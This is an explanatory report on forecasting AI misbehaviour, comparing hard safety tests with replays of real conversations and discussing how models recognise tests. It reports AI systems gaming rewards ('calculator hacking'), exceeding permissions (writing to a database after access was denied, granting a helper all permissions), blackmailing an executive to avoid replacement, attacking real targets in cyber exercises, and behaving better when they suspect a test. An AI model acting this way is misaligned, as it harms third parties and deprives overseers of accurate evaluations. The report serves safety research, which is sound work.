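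The developer also has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as errors in measurement.

GPT-6.2 Astra would have trouble qualifying for the exemption, even if GPT-6 Astra counted as a safe reference. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the 6.2 models are its most capable yet for cybersecurity tasks, which rules out the exemption for that risk unless the gain is minor. In biology, the new models did slightly worse on one group of tests and slightly better on another, so they would qualify only if OpenAI could justify calling the improvement minor.

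Under the benchmark condition, a less capable model counts as less dangerous. That makes sense for biological weapons, since a model with less knowledge of chemistry is less help to someone who wants to make a poison, but it makes less sense for failures that come from carelessness. A weaker model may be more likely to delete the wrong files, and a capability benchmark wouldn't reveal that. The third condition covers differences in the model's tendencies, but only those the developer knows about. Waymo, for example, presumably didn't know that its August 2025 software release would make cars drive past school buses.

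Allowing models from before the code to serve as references is a weak point, because they may never have gone through the full assessment. Risk could also drift upward gradually, as with "substantially equivalent" medical devices. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, and each increased the risk by 2%, ten releases would increase it by 22%. A developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same fully assessed one.

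## Do results on difficult prompts predict failures in ordinary use?

To check whether a hard test predicts ordinary failures, a researcher needs the same model's failure rates on the test and in ordinary use, and outsiders rarely have both. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had four models' scores on challenging prompts and could measure how those models behaved after release. They also tried a second forecasting method, deployment simulation, in which a developer replays past real conversations with a new model and counts how often it misbehaves.

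### How the replay works

The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

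The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so "ordinary use" here mostly means members of the public chatting in text.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before its release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. The model was already in use by then, but the new predictions were still blind because the team did not look at the real outcomes until the next day. The team later corrected two errors in the analysis, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

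### Which forecast got the direction right?

Scores on challenging prompts exist for nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. These are the six that the challenging prompts got wrong:

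| New model | Failure | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Unsafe on challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Extremism | 2.0 → 0.8 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

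The simulation got only the last one wrong. Its lead therefore comes from five cases, and three of those are ties at zero on extremism. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 large changes right and the challenging prompts got 7. For all changes, large and small, the scores are 17 and 16 out of 24. Only four of the 13 large changes involve GPT-5.4, where the predictions were blind. The simulation got all four right and the challenging prompts got two.

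The ties still show a weakness of small, hard tests. If a test had 200 extremism prompts and the model passed them all, its failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 1.5%. The results of such a test could easily stay the same while failures in ordinary use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. OpenAI reported that the next model, GPT-5.5, gave unsafe answers to 7.5% of the extremism prompts.

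### A high failure rate can still point the wrong way

On violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed on 2.9% of challenging prompts and in 0.016% of real replies. The hard test gave a rate about 180 times too high for ordinary use, and it also suggested that the model had got worse when it had got better. Both can happen even when every premise of the dominance theorem holds. Take the shop's second test again, with an old agent and an invented replacement:

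| | Share of test | Share of real use | Old agent fails | New agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 20% | 70% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Awkward | 30% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Hostile | 50% | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Overall in the test | | | 1.40% | 1.82% |
| Overall in real use | | | 0.75% | 0.57% |

Both agents fail more as requests get harder, and the test is harder than real use, so each agent's failure rate on the test is an upper bound on its failure rate in real use. But a shop that chose by test score would keep the agent that fails more in real use. The theorem applies to one system in two settings, so comparing two systems requires a further assumption, for instance that the new one is at least as good on every kind of request.

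The ratio between the two failure rates also varies by category. GPT-5.4's failure rate on challenging prompts was about 60 times its rate in real use for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for graphic violence. For extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, it had no failures on the challenging prompts, but 4.6 and 11.4 of every 100,000 real replies failed, respectively.

Williams and colleagues tried to predict real failure rates in each category from challenging-prompt scores by fitting a curve to data from the three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the challenging-prompt score had fallen from 7.7% to zero, so the curve predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, a sixteenth of the real rate. For harassment, the curve predicted 47.6, closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5, but the simulation was closer in six of the nine categories. Difficult tests are therefore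 of some use for forecasting when past scores can be compared with real failure rates, but three earlier models provide little data for this.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a failure that OpenAI was not yet tracking. The model would use its browser tool to do arithmetic, then behave as though it had searched the web. Even if the result is right, this misleads a user who thinks it comes from a source. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

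Calculator hacking was a new failure, so a set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly would be a poor place to look for it. Replay doesn't depend on knowing what to look for. When Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour over simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, they found calculator hacking. This was only one success, achieved in retrospect, and the failure was fairly common.

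*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a similar result from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users shared in 2023 and 2024. When the researchers replayed these conversations with GPT-5.1, calculator hacking appeared about as often as in real use. Evidently, something in ordinary conversations triggered it, including in conversations more than a year older than the model.

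The simulation then badly underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a sharp fall when the rate actually tripled. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users and requests were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay itself. Most of the largest errors came from the replay, and with a perfect replay the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team mainly suspects a mismatch between its sampling software and ChatGPT's, and has since fixed it. Tools are a lasting problem, because a web search during a replay may not return what it returned to the original user.

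The forecast used roughly the right shares p_k in the formula for the overall failure rate, but the wrong failure rates q_k. The same model behaved differently in the test and in use, even when given the same requests. Comparing the difficulty of the two mixes of requests could not have revealed this difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median replay error of only 1.2-fold after further changes. But that figure covers disallowed content, so it doesn't show that the simulation can now forecast misbehaviour with tools.

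### An estimate is not a bound

Across all three releases, OpenAI puts the simulation's median error at 1.5-fold. Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
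| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are very good, since the team forecast a tripling and a halving before seeing the outcomes. But the real rate was higher than the forecast in 12 of the 20 categories, and more than twice as high in five. A developer who wanted an upper bound would have had to multiply every forecast by four to cover 19 of the 20 categories, and the real rate of calculator hacking would still have been above its bound.

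Over all 20 categories, the simulation's predictions were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues stress the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of them, the simulation was closer than the assumption of no change. This comparison slightly favors the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by about that factor or more in those categories. The developer also learns which categories changed this much only after release.

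### Two harassment rates for GPT-5.5

OpenAI published results for GPT-5.5 on both difficult prompts and ordinary conversations. On challenging prompts about harassment, 17.8% of its answers were unsafe. In replayed ordinary conversations, about 0.056% of its replies would count as potential harassment. The first rate is about 318 times the second, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 handles real harassment requests 318 times better than test ones, because the second rate covers replies to all kinds of requests.

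The first rate is a share of prompts that all concern harassment. The second is a share of all replies, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, where harassment hardly comes up. Suppose that a share s of ordinary messages invites harassment and that the model fails on a share q of those. Ignoring failures elsewhere,

$$s \times q = 0.056\%.$$

The two published figures don't show whether the model fails more or less often on real harassment requests than on the challenging prompts. If 1% of messages invite harassment, the model fails on 5.6% of them, about a third of its rate on the challenging prompts. If 0.31% do, it fails on 17.8%, the same rate as on the challenging prompts. If only 0.2% do, it fails on 28%, so real harassment requests are harder for it than the challenging prompts.

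The 0.056% figure is enough for a claim about the total number of harassing replies. A company whose customers differ from ChatGPT's would need to know q. For example, a service that moderates arguments between neighbours might receive harassment-related messages 50 times as often.

Grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If a grader catches a share r of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless items, then

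$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}.$$

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harassment and wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 harmless replies. A measured rate of 0.056% would then mean a true rate of about 0.029%, and more than half of the flagged replies would be harmless. The same rate of false flags would barely affect the 17.8% figure.

Hard tests, too, can count permitted responses as failures. GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on challenging prompts about hate, and OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

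Nobody has fairly checked the 0.056% forecast against what happened after release, because OpenAI had changed its simulation too much, as it explains in the GPT-5.6 card. In that card, OpenAI forecasts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the 56 per 100,000 (0.056%) it forecast for GPT-5.5 less than three months earlier. But when OpenAI ran the new simulation on both models, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the drop probably comes from the change in measurement.

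### No attacks on planted targets, 34 serious flags in ordinary work

GPT-6 Astra seems to show the reverse pattern. It never attacked the planted targets in OpenAI's hacking exercises, but OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags in 54,218 replays of employees' coding tasks (0.063%).

These rates measure different things. In the hacking exercises, only a substantial attack on a planted service counted as a failure. In the replays, the monitor checked for 11 categories of misbehaviour and rated a case serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. In one flagged task, Astra had to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. It gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. A model could regularly do this without ever attacking a planted service.

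Another flagged case more closely resembles the hacking exercises, though one case can't show how often such failures happen. Astra had to add fake users to a test workspace. When it was denied access through the normal route, it used an administrative connection to write them straight into the database. As in the exercises, the model had a legitimate task, met an obstacle and could get round it by going somewhere it had no permission to go.

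The contrast shows that a model with a perfect score on one kind of failure can still seriously misbehave in other ways, but not that Astra behaves worse on easy tasks than on hard ones. To show that, OpenAI would have to count the same thing in both settings, for example by running the 11-category monitor on the hacking exercises.

Choosing a different hard test would also have reversed the contrast. Another of OpenAI's tests checks whether the model respects a warning or an "access denied" message that it encounters while working. Astra tried to get around the obstacle in 19% of runs, mostly in low-stakes situations. That is about 300 times its rate of serious flags in ordinary work, though here too the two figures count different things.

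All these tests agree that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but they disagree about how much:

| | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on planted targets | 55.4% | 0% |
| Getting round warnings | 64% | 19% |
| Serious flags in replayed work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Minor flags in replayed work | 19.5% | 13.6% |

The replays suggest a much smaller change in everyday work than a reader would expect from the first row alone. But one kind of flag, for searching out passwords and other credentials, became more common even in the replays.

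If the replays were independent and realistic, 34 flags would mean that the true rate of flagged behaviour was below about 0.084%, or 1 task in 1,200, at 95% confidence. Both conditions are doubtful. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each replay also covered only the last turn of a task.

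The monitor may also miss misbehaviour. OpenAI tested the version used for GPT-5.5 by deleting one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still detected 95% of the serious cases in some form, but rated fewer than half of them as serious. A new kind of misbehaviour could therefore be missing from the 34.

### Failures too rare or too new to replay

OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For anything rarer, it still relies on adversarial tests and targeted analysis. A developer who replaced the adversarial tests with replay would miss most catastrophic failures.

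Past conversations also can't contain requests for a tool that didn't exist yet. Sheahan and Carroll still got useful forecasts for most kinds of misbehaviour from WildChat conversations two or three years out of date, but their errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds most closely tied to agents' work, such as false claims about finished tasks. Two-thirds of the replayed conversations had at most two messages from the user, so they seldom resembled an agent's long tasks.

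Even without new tools, ordinary use keeps changing. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, a single model's failure rate varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions in those weeks, so changes in what people asked explain only part of the weekly variation. The team concluded that it should probably have replayed only the most recent conversations.

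### Oversampling risky cases and correcting for it

A developer can look for rare failures and still estimate how often they occur. The method is to replay risky conversations more often than they come up in real use, then give each failure among them less weight. With N replays, the estimate of the live failure rate is

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_{k(i)}}{r_{k(i)}}\, f_i ,$$

where f_i is 1 if replay i fails and 0 otherwise, k(i) is the kind of conversation, p is that kind's share of real use and r is its share of the replays. The fraction is the profile ratio. A kind of conversation that appears ten times too often in the replays counts for a tenth as much, so on average the estimate comes out right.

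Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, and 90% of the failures fall in the 1% of conversations that a lightweight filter marks as risky. If the developer replays 20,000 conversations chosen at random, the expected number of failures is 0.2, so the developer would probably see none. If half of the 20,000 replays are risky conversations, the developer would expect about nine failures. Risky conversations make up 1% of all conversations but 50% of the replays, so each of these failures is given a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimated failure rate is then 9 × 0.02 / 20,000, or 0.0009%, close to the true rate of 0.001%.

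However, the upper bound gets worse because the developer has now replayed only 10,000 unmarked conversations. Even if none fails, their failure rate could be as high as 0.03%. That is more than 30 times the estimate, and twice the bound from 20,000 randomly chosen replays with no failures. A single failure among the unmarked conversations would raise the estimate about twelvefold, because its weight is 1.98. The filter's definition of risky plays the same role here as the shop's definition of difficult. If the filter marks the wrong conversations, the estimate is still right on average, but any one estimate can be far off.

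Pinterest has used this method daily for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues choose which items to check based on how many people saw them and on a model's risk score. They also give every item some chance of selection, including those with no risk score. When the risk scores become less accurate, this usually widens the margin of error rather than biasing the estimate.

Similar methods can measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked several small models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

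To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of ordinary sampling. The unsafe version must be able to produce every answer that the original can, since the estimate would leave out any harmful answer that the unsafe version never gives. The results also apply only to the exact wording of a prompt, because innocent rephrasings changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

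In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in steps. They send a model random prompts, keep the fraction with the worst results, generate more prompts like those, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth twice, and a fifth of the third batch counts as severe failures, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. They needed as few as 200 prompts to measure how often models produce extremely long answers. But the prompts are strings of word fragments that no customer would write, and the researchers caution that the resulting probabilities don't estimate failure rates in real use.

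None of this works for an existing hard test unless the developer knows how likely each kind of conversation was to be included. Prompts collected because earlier models failed on them usually come without that information. A developer who draws difficult conversations at random from live traffic, and records the odds of selecting each one, can use the same failures both to improve the model and to estimate the failure rate. Prompts that involve a new tool have no live traffic to draw from, so the developer has to guess p.

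## What if the model can tell the harder test from real use?

Weighting the replays corrects for a test's unusual mix of requests, but not for a model that handles the same request differently in a test than when a customer sends it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgment, correct or not, that somebody is testing it. No matter how hard the test is, a model that acts on this judgment can break the dominance theorem's premise that it fails equally often on equally difficult requests in both settings.

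### Two failure rates for the same request

Take the shop's second test again, and suppose that the agent's failure rate depends on whether it believes a request is real. ("Believes" is shorthand here for whatever in the model makes it act one way or the other.)

| | Share of test | Share of real use | Failure rate if it believes the request is a test | Failure rate if it believes the request is real |
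|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 20% | 70% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Awkward | 30% | 20% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hostile | 50% | 10% | 1% | 4% |

Failure rises with difficulty in both of the last two columns, and the test is harder than real use. If the agent believed every request was real, it would fail on 2.8% of test requests and 1.5% of live ones, so the test would give a valid upper bound. But suppose it recognises 99% of test requests as tests and mistakes 5% of live requests for tests. If b is the share of requests that it believes are tests, its overall failure rate is

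$$q = \sum_k p_k\left[\,b\,q_k^{\text{test}} + (1-b)\,q_k^{\text{real}}\right].$$

With b at 0.99 in the test and 0.05 in real use, the agent fails on 0.69% of test requests and 1.44% of live ones, so the live failure rate is about twice the test rate that was supposed to be its upper bound.

The profile ratio gives an even worse result, because each of the three kinds of request now splits in two, depending on whether the agent believes the request is real. Routine requests that the agent believes are real make up 66.5% of real use but only 0.2% of the test. Without any assumption about difficulty, the 95% bound on the live failure rate after 1,000 clean tests rises from 1.05% to about 73%, because the agent believed only about ten of the 1,000 requests were real, and only two of those were routine.

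The developer can still get a useful bound on the live failure rate if the model's belief that a request is real has a limited effect. If failure is monotone and this belief multiplies the agent's failure rate by between 1 and c, the live failure rate is at most c times the test failure rate. In the table c is 10, so the test supports a bound of 6.9%. To find c for a real model, someone has to change what the model believes and measure how its failure rate changes.

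### How recognisable are tests?

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee its work.

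| | Labelled as a test when asked | Voiced awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of coding, mathematics and other abilities | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Scheming means covertly working against the people a model is supposed to serve. The copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

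These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about this while it worked. Nearly all of the 26.8% came from one large test of whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never voiced awareness of being tested in its reasoning, although the copy labelled at least 99.7% of those transcripts as tests. So a low rate of voiced awareness is poor evidence that a test looks real.

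Apollo Research had this problem with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports in the card that, at very high reasoning effort, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo gave such low rates little weight, partly because Astra voiced awareness so often.

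Astra's voiced awareness of being tested can't by itself explain its low failure rate in that task. If Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of the runs and all 17 falsifications came from the remaining runs, its failure rate in those runs would be 0.29%, still far below Sol's 36%. Apollo's caution makes more sense if Astra also recognised tests without mentioning it, as GPT-5.2 apparently could. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, so it's harder to interpret runs in which Astra doesn't mention being tested.

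### Better behaviour in a suspected test

The best-known evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment. Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and found damaging information about that executive. The researchers told the model to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real or an evaluation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it judged the situation to be real and in 6.5% of the runs where it judged it to be an evaluation.

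If the judgement caused the difference, c would be about 8.5 in this scenario, and a developer who saw only the runs the model judged to be staged would badly underestimate the risk. But the runs were grouped by the model's own judgement, so something else may explain the difference. More careful reasoning in some runs might have made the model more likely both to notice that the story was contrived and to reject blackmail. The comparison also covers only one extreme scenario, so 8.5 isn't a correction factor for other tests.

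OpenAI looks for a similar effect in Astra's reasoning. It calls it "oversight gaming" when a model acts on its thoughts about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI suggests treating tests with a lot of metagaming like tests the model saw during training. It acknowledges that its monitor can't establish causes, because it only interprets what the model wrote.

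AISI has the same reservation about its own tests of whether models undermine safety research. It can't rule out that models behave differently because they detect the evaluation, so good results in these tests don't show that models would never undermine safety research in real conditions.

### Recklessness when nothing seems real

A model can also be less careful when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose the shop's agent mishandles 10% of the orders it believes are fake and 0.1% of the rest. If it mistakes 5% of real orders for fake ones, perhaps because a customer has an odd name, it will mishandle about 0.6% of real orders. More than four-fifths of those will be orders it believed were fake.

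A test would overstate this agent's live failure rate, so the upper bound would still hold. But the developer might wrongly dismiss the failures on the grounds that the agent knew that nothing was at stake. Anthropic made this kind of mistake in July 2026, when it first reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment covering four incidents and seven test runs. A partner company had built all the exercises. The models were told in their instructions they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. They were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

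Anthropic's July report had described the incidents known at the time as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was a simulation. After further investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly concluded this in only about 1% of its actions.

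Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions could affect real systems. Shortly after it first committed to its harmful plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure later fell to almost zero, including when the model carried out the plan. This makes the belief, b, hard to use in the formula above, because it depends on what the model is already doing as well as on the setting.

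### Changing the belief and measuring the behaviour

Anthropic tested whether the belief mattered by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue from there. This is better evidence than the 2025 comparison because the researchers, not the model, chose which runs looked real.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | No significant change in behaviour |
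| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the target was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route |
| Research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% of runs |
| Research model | Replaced a real company's name with a fictitious one | Never backed off |
| Research model | Inserted a statement in its reasoning that the situation was real | Always backed off |
| Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Attacked much less often |

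The research model, an internal Anthropic model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, behaved very differently depending on whether it believed its target was real. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. When it was about to commit to its plan, signs that the target was real increased how often it said this was possible, from about 11% of runs to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Even after the plain statement, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of runs.

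Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Making that test more realistic would not have corrected the mistake, because the model was wrong about what it was permitted to do, not about whether the company was real.

These experiments have weaknesses. Anthropic restarted the models partway through transcripts that already contained questionable behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. An inserted sentence may also prompt a model to stop regardless of what it believes. Even with a neutral insertion in its reasoning, the research model backed off in 14% of runs, up from 5.5%. In a related experiment, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

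### AISI's replay of its own incident

UK AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had deliberately given the models internet access. Its *Incident Report* says that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, which involved several models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to compromise a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. AISI believes no harm resulted.

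iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged that the website hosting the project was probably real. But the model seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

AISI recreated the test in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so it is hard to attribute the attacks to a belief that the targets were fake. Other companies' models gave similar but less prominent results.

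Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model mentions the simulation in its reasoning. That seems right for a model like Mythos 5, which has also attacked real targets. It is less certain for GPT-6 Astra, which may have attacked targets in AISI's simulated exercises only because it recognised the simulation. But a model saying that a target is fake isn't enough to show that it attacked for that reason, since models in the earlier incidents said the same about real targets.

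When Anthropic reconstructed the Mythos 5 incident from its own tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Each time the newer models took such an action, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their failure rate against real targets could be lower than 30% if that belief made them reckless, or higher if suspecting a simulation made them more careful in the other 70% of runs.

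### How much does recognising a test matter?

One reply to these concerns is that a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed when it was given signs that its target was real, which supports this. GPT-5.6 Sol may be another example. During OpenAI's hacking exercises, it sometimes reasoned about how the planted targets had been set up, yet it attacked them in more than half of all runs. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did both in the same runs.

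Other evidence suggests that awareness does influence behaviour. Williams and colleagues had a monitor rate how much metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings are based on the model's reasoning, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment, but chance remarks in that reasoning are unlikely to explain them.

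Some remarks a model makes about being tested are unrelated to what the test measures. In the same hacking exercises, Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model can consider that possibility without realising that the developer has planted a forbidden target nearby. OpenAI therefore gives its monitor a description of what each test measures, so that the monitor doesn't count a general remark about being in a test as awareness of the trap.

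A developer can also remove the runs in which a model voiced awareness of being tested and check whether the result changes. OpenAI did this with its replays of employees' coding tasks, in which Astra voiced awareness 9.6% of the time and Sol 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer after excluding tasks in which either model voiced awareness. So Astra's voiced awareness doesn't explain its better score, but the filter can't remove runs in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

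Realistic replay is a more direct remedy, and it worked well for chat. Replayed conversations looked no more like tests to GPT-5.2 than real ones did. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the model would voice awareness of being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 2.2. The coding replays were less convincing. Astra's rate was 9.6%, compared with 0.76% in the original tasks, but several models had produced the originals, so differences between models may explain part of the gap.

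Much of the remaining difficulty is in making the tools respond realistically. In an earlier version of OpenAI's comparison of real and replayed coding runs, Williams and colleagues found that the judging model mistook the replay for the real run 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information. When the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code and records of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

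But a replay can reproduce only situations that have already occurred. Ordinary logs contain few cases where an agent could break into another company's systems, so developers have to stage them, and a staged situation is easier to recognise as a test. Developers may also fail to think of the situation they need to test. For example, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real.

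Real use of an earlier model provides evidence that doesn't come from tests. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relies partly on the wide use of Opus 4.5, a similar model that had shown no significant warning signs of consistently pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic warns that this argument can't cover all future models. It also considers its case weaker against harmful goals that appear only in certain situations, because its case there depends more on which scenarios it tested.
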